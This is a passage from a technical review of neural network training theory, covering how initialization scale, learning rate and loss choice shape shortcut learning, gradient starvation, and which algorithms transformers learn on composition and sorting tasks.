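George and colleagues found differences mainly early in training. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied the end of training in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, and trained most of their networks to fit every training example. Networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on misleading cues. This held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets on several artificial image sets, such as colored digits whose color matched the digit in 97.5% of training examples. It also held for a vision transformer on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where hair color was now the cue and gender the label.

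Barsbey and colleagues propose that, once a network has learned the cue, a large learning rate makes its weights and outputs grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong on the exceptions. Suppose there are two classes, 2.5% of the examples are exceptions, and the network predicts from the cue alone. At a margin of 1, the exceptions contribute about 10% of the logistic loss. At a margin of 5, they contribute 95%, because the loss on ordinary examples has almost vanished. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's equation, the balance point for 2.5% exceptions is a margin of 3.7, so a network at 5 has overshot it and the gradient shrinks the weight on the cue. With a small learning rate, the network can instead keep the cue and memorize the exceptions. Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy rose with the largest share of the loss that the exceptions reached during training, which supports this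 explanation but does not prove it.

The learning rate complicates any explanation based on scale alone, because two networks with the same σ and output multiplier can end up relying on different features if their learning rates differ. Barsbey and colleagues found that small learning rates increased reliance on cues, while George and colleagues observed that very small learning rates keep a network closer to its linear approximation. Together, these results suggest that lazier training does not always reduce reliance on cues.

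George and colleagues checked whether the learning rate could explain their results. In the experiment with random labels, they varied it from 0.01 down to 0.000001 at a multiplier of 1. Compared at equal progress, all the runs followed nearly the same path, unlike runs with different multipliers, so the learning rate is unlikely to explain the early differences. But the test used wrong labels rather than a misleading cue, and its learning rates did not exceed 0.01, whereas Barsbey and colleagues used rates of up to about 0.1 in many experiments. The two findings are compatible if the multiplier mainly affects how soon the network starts to learn the exceptions, while a large learning rate weakens the cue after the network has learned it. Separating these effects would require varying the learning rate at each initialization scale.

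In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), networks trained on colored digits relied first on color and only later on the digit's shape. Noise in the data could keep them relying mainly on color, and the size of this effect varied with batch size.

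## Competition between features in the lazy regime

In the two-feature model, when σ is large, the background and the shape both contribute to the output, in proportion to their squared strengths. This fits a common claim that large initial weights keep many features while small ones select only one. However, the two-feature result assumes squared error. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, under which features can suppress one another even if the tangent kernel never changes.

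### Confident examples stop supplying gradient

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues introduced the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) for cases where frequent features keep a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues formally defined the term for classifiers in the lazy regime.

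Let the margin $m_i$ be the output on example $i$ times its label, which is +1 or −1. The cross-entropy loss on that example is $\ln(1+e^{-m_i})$, and the residual is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{m_i}},$$

which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The residual is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. An example that the network already classifies confidently therefore adds almost nothing to the gradient.

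A lazy network's output is linear in θ, the change in its weights. Pezeshki and colleagues build a matrix with one row per training example, which is the gradient of the output at initialization multiplied by the example's label. They split this matrix into features with a singular value decomposition. Each feature $j$ is a direction in weight space with a strength $s_j$, whose square is an eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. The entry $U_{ij}$ of the left singular matrix measures how much feature $j$ supports the correct label on example $i$. The network's response to feature $j$ is $z_j = \sum_i U_{ij} m_i$, where $m_i$ is the network's output on example $i$ multiplied by the example's label.

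With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on the weights, training ends at

$$z_j^* = \frac{s_j^2}{\lambda}\sum_i U_{ij}\, r_i^*.$$

Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

so that strengthening feature $i$ lowers the network's final response to feature $j$.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with two training examples. Feature 1 supports the correct label on both, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Feature 2 supports it on example 2, with a weight of 0.8, but counts against it on example 1, with a weight of −0.6. The table gives the optimum for λ = 1 when feature 2 has a strength of 2.

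| Strength of feature 1 | Residual, example 1 | Residual, example 2 | Response to feature 1 | Response to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.261 | 0.261 | 1.46 | 0.209 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.141 | 2.76 | 0.188 |
| 6 | 0.057 | 0.091 | 3.62 | 0.155 |

Feature 2 is equally strong in every row, but the network's response to it falls by a quarter. Only example 2 increases this response, and feature 1 makes the network confident on that example before feature 2 has contributed much.

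Pezeshki and colleagues prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when each feature belongs mainly to its own group of examples and the overlap is small. The proof uses an approximation of the optimum, but the results in the table, which don't depend on that approximation, show the same effect when the overlap is large.

In the cow photographs, the background and the shape form a single feature in this sense, just as they formed a single mode in a linear network, so the background's share is 61% under cross-entropy too. They cannot be two separate features because the columns of $U$ are perpendicular, which means that if one feature supports the label on every example, any other must oppose it on some.

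### Competition through the loss and through growth

An equation from Tachet des Combes and colleagues separates the two kinds of competition. They train both layers of a ReLU network on classes that each consist of copies of one vector $x$. If the layers start balanced, the output $u$ in the direction of the correct label grows at the rate

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2\|x\|\,u\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{u}},$$

apart from a factor for how common the class is. The factor $2\|x\|u$ is the tangent kernel, which rises with the output and makes growth self-reinforcing. The factor $1/(1+e^u)$ is the residual. In the lazy regime the kernel keeps its starting value, so only the residual changes.

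When features compete through growth, a small lead can become a complete win because the leading feature grows faster and faster before the residual runs out. Competition through the loss lacks this feedback. The stronger feature still shrinks the residuals that drive learning of the weaker one, but this only reduces how much of the weaker feature is learned, as in the table.

For a fixed kernel, the loss with the weight penalty is convex and has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point. The random initial weights therefore affect the outcome only through the kernel they produce, and in a wide network this kernel hardly varies between seeds.

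With squared error, the features defined by the singular value decomposition do not compete, because the residual splits into independent components. Cross-entropy couples the network's responses to these features, because the residual on an example depends nonlinearly on its total margin. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that this difference may explain reports that classifiers trained with squared error are more robust.

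### A penalty on the outputs

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}m_i^2$ on each output. If the network is flexible enough to set each training output separately, the optimum satisfies

$$\lambda m_i = r_i.$$

This condition does not depend on the feature strengths. With λ = 0.25, both margins in the two-example case are 1.04, and the response to feature 2 stays at 0.209 no matter how strong feature 1 becomes. In effect, every example now has the same finite target, so a lazy network trained this way still divides the output between redundant features by the sharing rule.

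Pezeshki and colleagues first tested the output penalty on two crescent-shaped classes in the plane, using a ReLU network with 500 hidden units. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap between the classes, the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. The output penalty restored the curved boundary, but weight decay and several other standard methods did not.

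In a second experiment, a network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, and color matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on gray images. The penalized network still learned color. On blank colored images, both networks followed the color and scored 9.4%, but the penalized one was much less confident, so a digit's shape could outweigh the color when a digit was present.

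On the CelebA hair-color task, the penalty raised accuracy on the worst group from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. However, the researchers chose the penalty's settings based on performance on the difficult groups, and they tuned the digit experiment on the test environment. All the networks also trained in the rich regime, where features may also compete through growth. The results therefore support the penalty more directly than the lazy theory, and they provide little evidence about initialization scale.

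### Relying on a shortcut without the conditions for starvation

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a linear example that the starvation theorem does not cover. The model has one weight per input, so its tangent kernel is constant at every σ and the example isolates the effect of the loss. The core feature has size 1 and always equals the label. A shortcut of size 10 agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. The other 298 inputs are random noise.

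The model fit all 1,000 training examples. When Puli and colleagues reversed the shortcut's correlation with the label, test accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. On new examples, the model was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it disagreed. The model had used noise to fit the training examples where the shortcut disagreed with the label, although the core feature alone could have classified every example correctly.

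Puli and colleagues attribute reliance on the shortcut to the large margins that training with cross-entropy favors. If a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on this loss approaches the direction of the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Reaching that margin takes a weight of 1 on the core feature, but for the ordinary examples a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut is enough.

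Suppose that 10 of 20,000 training examples are exceptions to the shortcut and that there are 10,000 noise inputs. The shortcut gives each exception a margin of −1, so the noise weights have to add 2 to bring it to 1. The squares of these noise weights sum to about 0.004. The shortcut contributes another 0.01, for a total of about 0.014, compared with 1 for the core feature. Random effects of the noise weights on the other examples raise the total, but it stays well below 0.1. Combining the shortcut with memorization therefore requires a smaller sum of squared weights than the correct rule, even though the model has fewer weights than examples.

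Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature when exceptions are rare, the shortcut is large, and there are enough noise inputs. They also explain why the output penalty raises test accuracy to 100% here. The penalty favors equal margins, and in a linear model with fewer weights than examples, only the core feature can give every example exactly the same margin.

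The starvation theorem requires the gradients on different examples to be nearly perpendicular. In the linear example, two inputs with the same label and the same shortcut value have an inner product of about 101 and a squared length of about 400, so the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.25. The theorem therefore does not cover this example, but that does not rule out the mechanism behind starvation. Confident examples still lose their influence on the gradient, so the exceptions come to determine most of it. The two accounts also describe the same kind of endpoint, because a very small weight penalty leads to nearly the max-margin direction. Puli and colleagues' account is more informative here because it explains why the model fits the exceptions using noise instead of the core feature.

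They also tested the output penalty on Waterbirds and CelebA with pre-trained ResNet-50 networks. Averaged over two seeds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA. Even without the penalty, their CelebA network, trained with a tuned learning rate and weight decay, did far better than the 40% in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment. Better tuning alone might have produced much of the gain in that experiment.

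### How much of the input each regime uses

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) compares rich and lazy initializations. Both start with first-layer weight vectors of similar length. They differ mainly in the last layer, which divides its sum over the $h$ hidden units by $h$ in the rich case and by $\sqrt h$ in the lazy case.

For the rich regime, Morwani and colleagues consider inputs whose entries are independent given the label. A single threshold separates the classes on only one entry, but at least one other entry also determines the label through a nonlinear rule. They prove that if an infinitely wide ReLU network trained with cross-entropy converges, and some technical conditions hold, its output depends only on the entry that a single threshold separates. This holds no matter how many other entries could predict the label.

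The lazy theorem covers one special data set. The first entry of each input is $c$ for one class and $-c$ for the other. Each remaining entry is randomly +1 or −1 for the first class and always 0 for the second, so any one of them also determines the label. If there are enough entries, and $c$ is at least 7 but small compared with the square root of their number, the predicted label depends only on the first entry, so replacing all the others with those of an example from the opposite class does not change it. The other entries may still affect the size of the output, which the theorem does not cover.

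With $c = 7$ and 10,000 other entries, the classes are 14 apart along the first entry and 100 apart along the rest. A classifier that used the other entries could therefore tolerate much larger disturbances. Because the signs of these entries are random, detecting them requires a nonlinear function that the kernel represents weakly, so the lazy network neglects them.

Morwani and colleagues then trained networks with 100 hidden units on the 2,048 outputs of a frozen, pre-trained ResNet-50. For each network, they looked for a few input directions that determined its predictions. To test these directions, they kept an image's values along them and replaced everything else with another image's values.

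| Data set | Rich: directions kept | Rich: accuracy before and after replacement | Lazy: directions kept | Lazy: accuracy before and after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette photographs, two classes | 1 | 93.1%, 89.9% | 1 | 92.8%, 90.1% |
| Imagenette photographs, multiclass | 10 | 79.5%, 75.9% | 15 | 80.0%, 68.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9%, 91.5% | 6 | 90.5%, 89.7% |
| MNIST digits joined to CIFAR images | 1 | 99.7%, 94.2% | 2 | 99.7%, 99.5% |

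Networks in both regimes used only a tiny part of the input, although new networks trained on the remaining input directions still reached high accuracy. But the effective rank of the first-layer weights dropped sharply during rich training and stayed high during lazy training. A high-rank weight matrix is therefore poor evidence that a network uses many features.

The number of directions a model's output depends on does not show how many features the model uses. For example, a linear model that gives the background 61% of the output and the shape 39% uses both features, but its output depends on only one direction. Morwani and colleagues' comparison of the rich and lazy regimes is also rough, because they read the rich network's directions from its weights but found the lazy network's by an optimization designed to preserve its predictions.

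In a related test, pairs of rich networks trained from different seeds shared at least 93% of their mistakes on every data set, so random starts had little influence on these networks, unlike in Allen-Zhu and Li's account of image classes. The frozen ResNet gave every network the same inputs, which may explain part of the agreement.

### Which features a lazy network keeps

A lazy network keeps redundant features in proportion to the weight its kernel gives them. We can calculate these weights from the formula that Morwani and colleagues use for an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network. For an input with $d$ entries, each +1 or −1, a product of two entries has about $0.95/d$ times the weight of a single entry. Without bias terms, a product of three entries has zero weight, so this kernel cannot represent it.

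In LaBonte and Muthukumar's exclusive-or task, the shortcut is a single input entry, while the true rule is a product of two. Suppose inputs have 100 entries and a lazy network is trained with squared error on every input where the shortcut agrees with the rule. The network then takes 99% of its output from the shortcut and 1% from the rule. It uses both features, but its answer follows the shortcut whenever they disagree.

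The same happens to a small feature. If the shortcut in Puli and colleagues' example always agreed with the label, a linear model trained with squared error would also take 99% of its output from the shortcut, because the shortcut is ten times the size of the core feature. Adding examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label makes the core feature useful, but the max-margin calculation shows that the model may memorize those examples instead.

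The claim about large initializations therefore holds for features that the kernel represents with similar strength. These features all contribute to the output, and in a wide network the size of each contribution hardly depends on the random seed. A feature that the kernel represents weakly can contribute so little that it never changes a prediction. Increasing σ further does not help once training is lazy, because multiplying all the network's weights by the same constant does not change the kernel's relative weighting of features. Changing the architecture or pre-training the network can alter that weighting.

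## Transformers and image models trained across a range of scales

Most of the experiments so far changed the output multiplier or compared one rich setting with one lazy one. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) varied the size of the initial weights in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In its task, two rules fit the training data but give different answers on a case left out of training.

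### Two rules for an unseen pair

Each input is a list of nine numbers. Two neighboring entries, called anchors, are instructions that the network has to apply to the number just before them. Anchor 1 adds 5, anchor 2 adds 1, anchor 3 subtracts 2 and anchor 4 subtracts 8. For example, 50 followed by anchors 1 and 2 gives 56. The other entries are noise.

Four anchors make 16 ordered pairs, 14 of which follow the rule above in training. The pair (3, 4) is deliberately given the wrong answer, with 6 subtracted instead of 10. The pair (4, 3) is left out of training to test how the network handles it.

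A network that has learned the four operations separately will store (3, 4) as an exception and otherwise follow the composition rule, so it will subtract 10. Because the order of additions and subtractions doesn't affect the result, a network can also fit all the training data with a symmetric rule, which ignores the order of the anchors and assigns one answer to each of the ten unordered pairs. A network that learns this rule will subtract 6.

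Zhang and colleagues initialized each layer's weights with a standard deviation between about $d^{-0.3}$ and $d^{-0.8}$, where $d$ is the layer's number of inputs. For 400 inputs, this range runs from 0.17 to 0.008, and the common choice $d^{-0.5}$ gives 0.05. Small weights favored the composition rule and larger ones favored the symmetric rule. The two-layer models they analyzed in detail followed the composition rule at 0.008 and the symmetric rule at 0.05. Deep models with still larger weights did poorly even on pairs from their training data. A GPT-2 model showed the same trend over a narrower range of scales, with four runs per setting.

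The main comparison shows which rules a network can learn at some learning rate, but not how often it learns each one. Zhang and colleagues used three seeds and nine learning rates per seed. For each seed, they took the best accuracy on each rule separately across the learning rates, then averaged over the seeds. A setting could therefore score highly on both rules if some learning rates led to composition and others to symmetry. The researchers also didn't vary how strongly the training data favored either rule, for instance by changing the number of exceptional pairs, so the experiment doesn't estimate how large that preference must be for a network to learn one rule over the other.

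In another test, they left both (3, 4) and (4, 3) out of training and fixed the weight scale at $d^{-0.5}$. Larger learning rates and stronger weight decay raised the accuracy of the composition rule on (4, 3).

### Why small weights might favor composition

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to complexity. A network with small weights has to build up its capacity during training, so it tends to learn four operations rather than ten pair rules. Several measurements fit this account. In the small-weight models, the input weights of many neurons pointed in a few shared directions, which they call condensation. The embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers, were arranged in numerical order. The direction in which the embeddings varied most also grew before the others, much as the modes of a linear network do.

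The two kinds of model also differed in attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a transformer. In a composing model, the first layer brought the starting number to each anchor separately. In a symmetric model, the first layer merged the two anchors, and the second layer added the number.

This shows that condensation accompanies composition, but not that condensation causes composition. Pathway counting, from the routing task of Saxe and colleagues, suggests another explanation, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. The operation for anchor 1 appears in seven of the 15 training pairs, while the rule for an unordered pair appears in at most two. A shared operation therefore gets training signal from more examples, which should help it most when small weights give the solutions time to compete.

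### Weight decay and a second look at small weights

In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on a harder version of the task, in which each of eight anchors shuffles 16 symbols in its own random way. The result depends on the order of the shuffles, so the symmetric rule no longer works. A model can either compose the shuffles or memorize every pair. The models trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs and were tested for composition on the other 19.

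Without weight decay, accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed between 13% and 17% at every initialization scale, so small weights alone were not enough. With suitable weight decay, average accuracy was highest, at 90%, when the initialization scale was 0.8 times the common choice of $1/\sqrt d$. All 12 seeds reached at least 84% at 1.1 times the common scale, but only eight exceeded 50% at half the common scale.

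This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that smaller weights favored composition, but the evidence is too weak to settle the question. If the two scales had the same success rate, a gap as large as 12 against eight would arise in about 9% of comparisons. The tasks also differ in which solutions other than composition a network could learn.

In Ali's theory, memorization trains one weight per pair, while composition multiplies two weights. These correspond to growth orders 1 and 2 in the two-feature model. Smaller starting weights delay composition but not memorization, so the network memorizes first and the residual shrinks before composition develops. Weight decay then erodes the memorized answers, which restores some residual for composition to fit. Ali estimates that the delay grows as $1/\sigma^2$, but this estimate relies on a linear approximation around the starting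 weights. For growth order 2, the two-feature model suggests a delay closer to $\ln(1/\sigma)$.

The theory also implies that the timing of weight decay matters, and Ali found a large effect. In runs of 20,000 steps, applying weight decay only during the first 5,000 gave 15% accuracy, the same as no weight decay. Applying it only from step 5,000 to step 10,000 gave 93%, about as good as applying it throughout. Starting the first window 100 steps later raised average accuracy to 61%, and starting it 400 steps later raised it to 93%. Because the window always lasted 5,000 steps, a later start also meant a later end, so this test doesn't show which of the two mattered.

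### Two sorting algorithms and 100 seeds

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on repeatability. The researchers trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. All the networks sorted random lists of that length perfectly, but they used different algorithms. Some still worked after the researchers removed the second attention layer, while others failed completely. The networks that used both layers could also sort much longer lists.

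Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer its own σ and trained 100 seeds per setting. With σ = 0.01 in both layers, 26% of the networks learned the two-layer algorithm. Raising only the second layer's σ to 0.013 increased this share to 100%, while raising only the first layer's σ to 0.012 reduced it to zero.

These are deterministic wins by the definition used here. With 100 successes in 100 runs, the true rate is probably above 97%. Changing the size of one layer's starting weights by 20% or 30% was enough to produce them, but that is a large change compared with chance variation, since the typical size of the weights in a matrix of 4,096 varies by only about 1% between seeds. So when both layers have the same σ, the random directions of the weights are a more likely reason than their size for seeds learning different algorithms.

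Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a layer with larger weights receives larger gradients and develops first. If the first layer solves the task alone, little error remains to train the second. This explanation is plausible, but they used the AdamW optimizer, which largely cancels differences in gradient size between layers, so larger gradients alone probably do not explain the result.

They also came closer than Zhang and colleagues to varying one solution's advantage. When the numbers came from a range of 64, nearly all networks used one attention layer. With a range of 512, most used two, perhaps because a single attention layer is worse at distinguishing neighboring values. Increasing the embedding width had the opposite effect. At a range of 256, the share of networks using both layers fell from 100% at a width of 32 to zero at a width of 80. These changes make one algorithm easier or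 harder to learn, but they don't give a value for the predictive advantage δ.

On one task, finding the smallest number in a list, the networks that used one attention layer did better on longer lists than those that used both.

### Image models across ten orders of magnitude

Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, ran a much wider sweep on image models. They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers on digits, CIFAR images and TinyImageNet. They divided the last layer's sum by the width and by a constant γ, which ranged from 0.00001 to 100,000. The output multiplier is therefore proportional to 1/γ, and a large γ means rich training. (The papers on transformers above use γ for other quantities.) Each training step used new or freshly altered images, which kept overfitting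 to repeated examples from affecting the comparison.

The best learning rate changed with γ in two different ways. For a network with $L$ layers of weights trained by ordinary gradient descent, it was proportional to

$$\gamma^2 \ \text{ for } \gamma \ll 1, \qquad \gamma^{2/L} \ \text{ for } \gamma \gg 1.$$

A model with a single number $w$ explains both. All $L$ weights equal $w$ and start at 1, and the output is $(w^L-1)/\gamma$. To fit a target of 1, $w$ has to reach $(1+\gamma)^{1/L}$. If γ is small, $w$ barely moves. If γ is large, $w$ has to grow to about $\gamma^{1/L}$. At the solution, the curvature of the loss is

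$$\frac{L^2}{\gamma^2}(1+\gamma)^{2-2/L},$$

and the stability limit described earlier, a learning rate of 2 divided by this curvature, gives both scaling laws.

The model also relates γ to σ, based on how far the weights have to grow. In a four-layer network, γ = 10,000 is like starting each weight at a tenth of its final size, and even the largest γ in the sweep corresponds to shrinking the weights by a factor of only about 18. This conversion assumes that the network has no normalization layers.

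### Why a fixed learning rate can mislead

A researcher who varies the initialization scale but not the learning rate can mistake the effects of a badly tuned optimizer for those of the regime. The table shows the model above applied to a four-layer network.

| γ | Largest stable learning rate | Steps to fit half the target at a learning rate of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000012 | never (training diverges) |
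| 1 | 0.044 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | about 300 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 | about 31,000 |

If every run stopped after 10,000 steps, only the two middle settings would seem to work. The richest network, at γ = 10,000, would appear to fail because of its learning rate. With a learning rate of 12, it would fit half the target in about 100 steps.

In networks with more than two layers of weights, a sufficiently large γ makes the plateau longer than any given training run, even at the best stable learning rate. Atanasov and colleagues found that this happened at smaller values of γ in deeper networks. They could train two-layer networks even at the largest values of γ.

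In the lazy regime, a learning rate that is slightly too large can make the loss rise sharply and then fall again as the weights move to a flatter region, an effect known as a catapult. With cross-entropy, this happens for learning rates between roughly γ² and γ, a thousandfold range at γ = 0.001. The tangent kernel changes during a catapult, so a small γ does not guarantee lazy training at these learning rates.

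### Loss curves and accuracy at the rich extreme

With the learning rate tuned, the loss of very rich networks stayed flat for a long time, then dropped suddenly and sometimes paused at further plateaus. A vision transformer trained on TinyImageNet had two more plateaus after the first drop. During the first plateau, the hidden representations were already aligning with the labels, as in the linear networks described earlier. When Atanasov and colleagues measured time as steps times learning rate divided by γ, the early parts of the loss curves for different large values of γ nearly coincided.

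Accuracy generally rose with γ and then levelled off. Networks with γ well above 1 did as well as those with γ = 1, or better, if they trained long enough to leave the plateau, but the richest networks looked worse when training was shorter. Geiger and colleagues, among others, had earlier found that strong feature learning sometimes reduced accuracy when training data were repeated. Atanasov and colleagues' result suggests that part of this drop came from overfitting to a limited data set.

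Late in training, networks with different large values of γ also gave similar outputs, but rich networks differed from lazy ones. The experiments did not include two features that were each sufficient for the task, so they do not show which one either kind of network would use.

### What weakens the link between σ and the regime

Normalization layers, which rescale a layer's activity to a standard size, can remove the link between weight size and regime. If normalization directly follows a layer, making all of that layer's weights ten times smaller doesn't change the output. But the gradient becomes ten times larger, so each step of ordinary gradient descent changes the weights 100 times as much relative to their size. σ therefore acts mainly as a learning-rate setting for that layer.

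Transformers don't normalize everything, which may be why σ still mattered in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Attention scores are products of two vectors, each produced by its own weight matrix, so they shrink with σ². For normalized inputs of width 400, their typical size is about 1 when σ = 0.05 and 0.03 when σ = 0.008. A transformer with small initial weights therefore starts by averaging almost evenly over the available positions, and it has to learn which ones to weight more heavily. Some newer models also normalize the vectors that produce the scores, which removes this effect.

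An output multiplier placed after the last normalization layer avoids the problem because no later layer cancels it. Atanasov and colleagues saw the same general pattern of lazy and rich training in vision transformers. Removing layer normalization from these networks lowered the maximum usable learning rate and made that limit much sharper.

Adaptive optimizers weaken the link in another way. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent size, so small gradients no longer make weights grow slowly. Muon does something similar for whole matrices. Atanasov and colleagues analyzed a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. They found that the best learning rate is proportional to γ in the lazy regime and $\gamma^{1/L}$ in the rich one, and that the network leaves its starting plateau almost at once, without the silent alignment seen under gradient descent.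 Tests with Adam on a convolutional network supported the learning-rate scaling. However, Zhang and colleagues trained their transformers with AdamW, as did Gatmiry and colleagues, and the initial weights still affected the outcome in both cases.

Fine-tuning starts from pre-trained weights, so σ applies directly only to newly added layers. Rescaling the pre-trained weights would also change what the network computes. An experimenter can instead change the output multiplier, as George and colleagues did when they fine-tuned a ResNet on Waterbirds. In that case, the features the network already has may matter more than the size of its original random weights.

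### Language models and ordinary practice

Ordinary networks seem to train in the rich regime, but not at its small-weight extreme. The rapid early change in the tangent kernel, described in the first section, is direct evidence of rich training in image networks, but the evidence for language models is less direct. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) report that reducing the initialization scale consistently improved pre-training, especially on tasks that require reasoning. This suggests that common scales are larger than ideal. They also found that two widely used settings limit the benefit, and that below a critical scale, reasoning improves but training suffers. Simon and colleagues also treat small initialization as a limit that helps explain training in theory, not as a description of practice.

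Zhang and colleagues had found a similar benefit in a smaller test. They trained GPT-2 Medium on 40 billion tokens (pieces of text) of either code or code mixed with Wikipedia. In both cases, the model with smaller initial weights ended up predicting the next token better. It overtook the model with larger initial weights after about 2 billion tokens on code, but only after about 30 billion on the mixture. This difference in timing fits their view that small weights favor reasoning over memorization, although code and encyclopedia articles differ in many other ways.

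Their other tests on more realistic tasks are harder to interpret because they changed σ and weight decay together, so the effect of σ alone is unclear. Small initial weights with strong weight decay beat large initial weights with weak weight decay on SCAN and COGS, which test whether a model can recombine familiar words or commands, and on a logic task called PrOntoQA. On another SCAN test, Ali's transformers never learned to compose, whatever the weight-decay schedule.

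Follow-up work also treats σ and weight decay as a pair. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports benefits on several real-world tasks, but analyzes internal mechanisms only in small models and on synthetic data. *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (2025) applies the same two controls to language model pre-training. According to Ali, *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) gives a partial theory of the effect, based on how the embeddings and attention change during training.

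Researchers cannot tell from better predictions or reasoning scores which of two sufficient features a language model relies on. To find out, they would need pre-training data with two known cues, a separate test for each cue and many seeds at every σ, with the learning rate tuned each time. The sorting experiment comes closest, but it uses only two-layer networks and one task. None of the experiments in this section involve reinforcement learning agents, whose training data also change as they learn.
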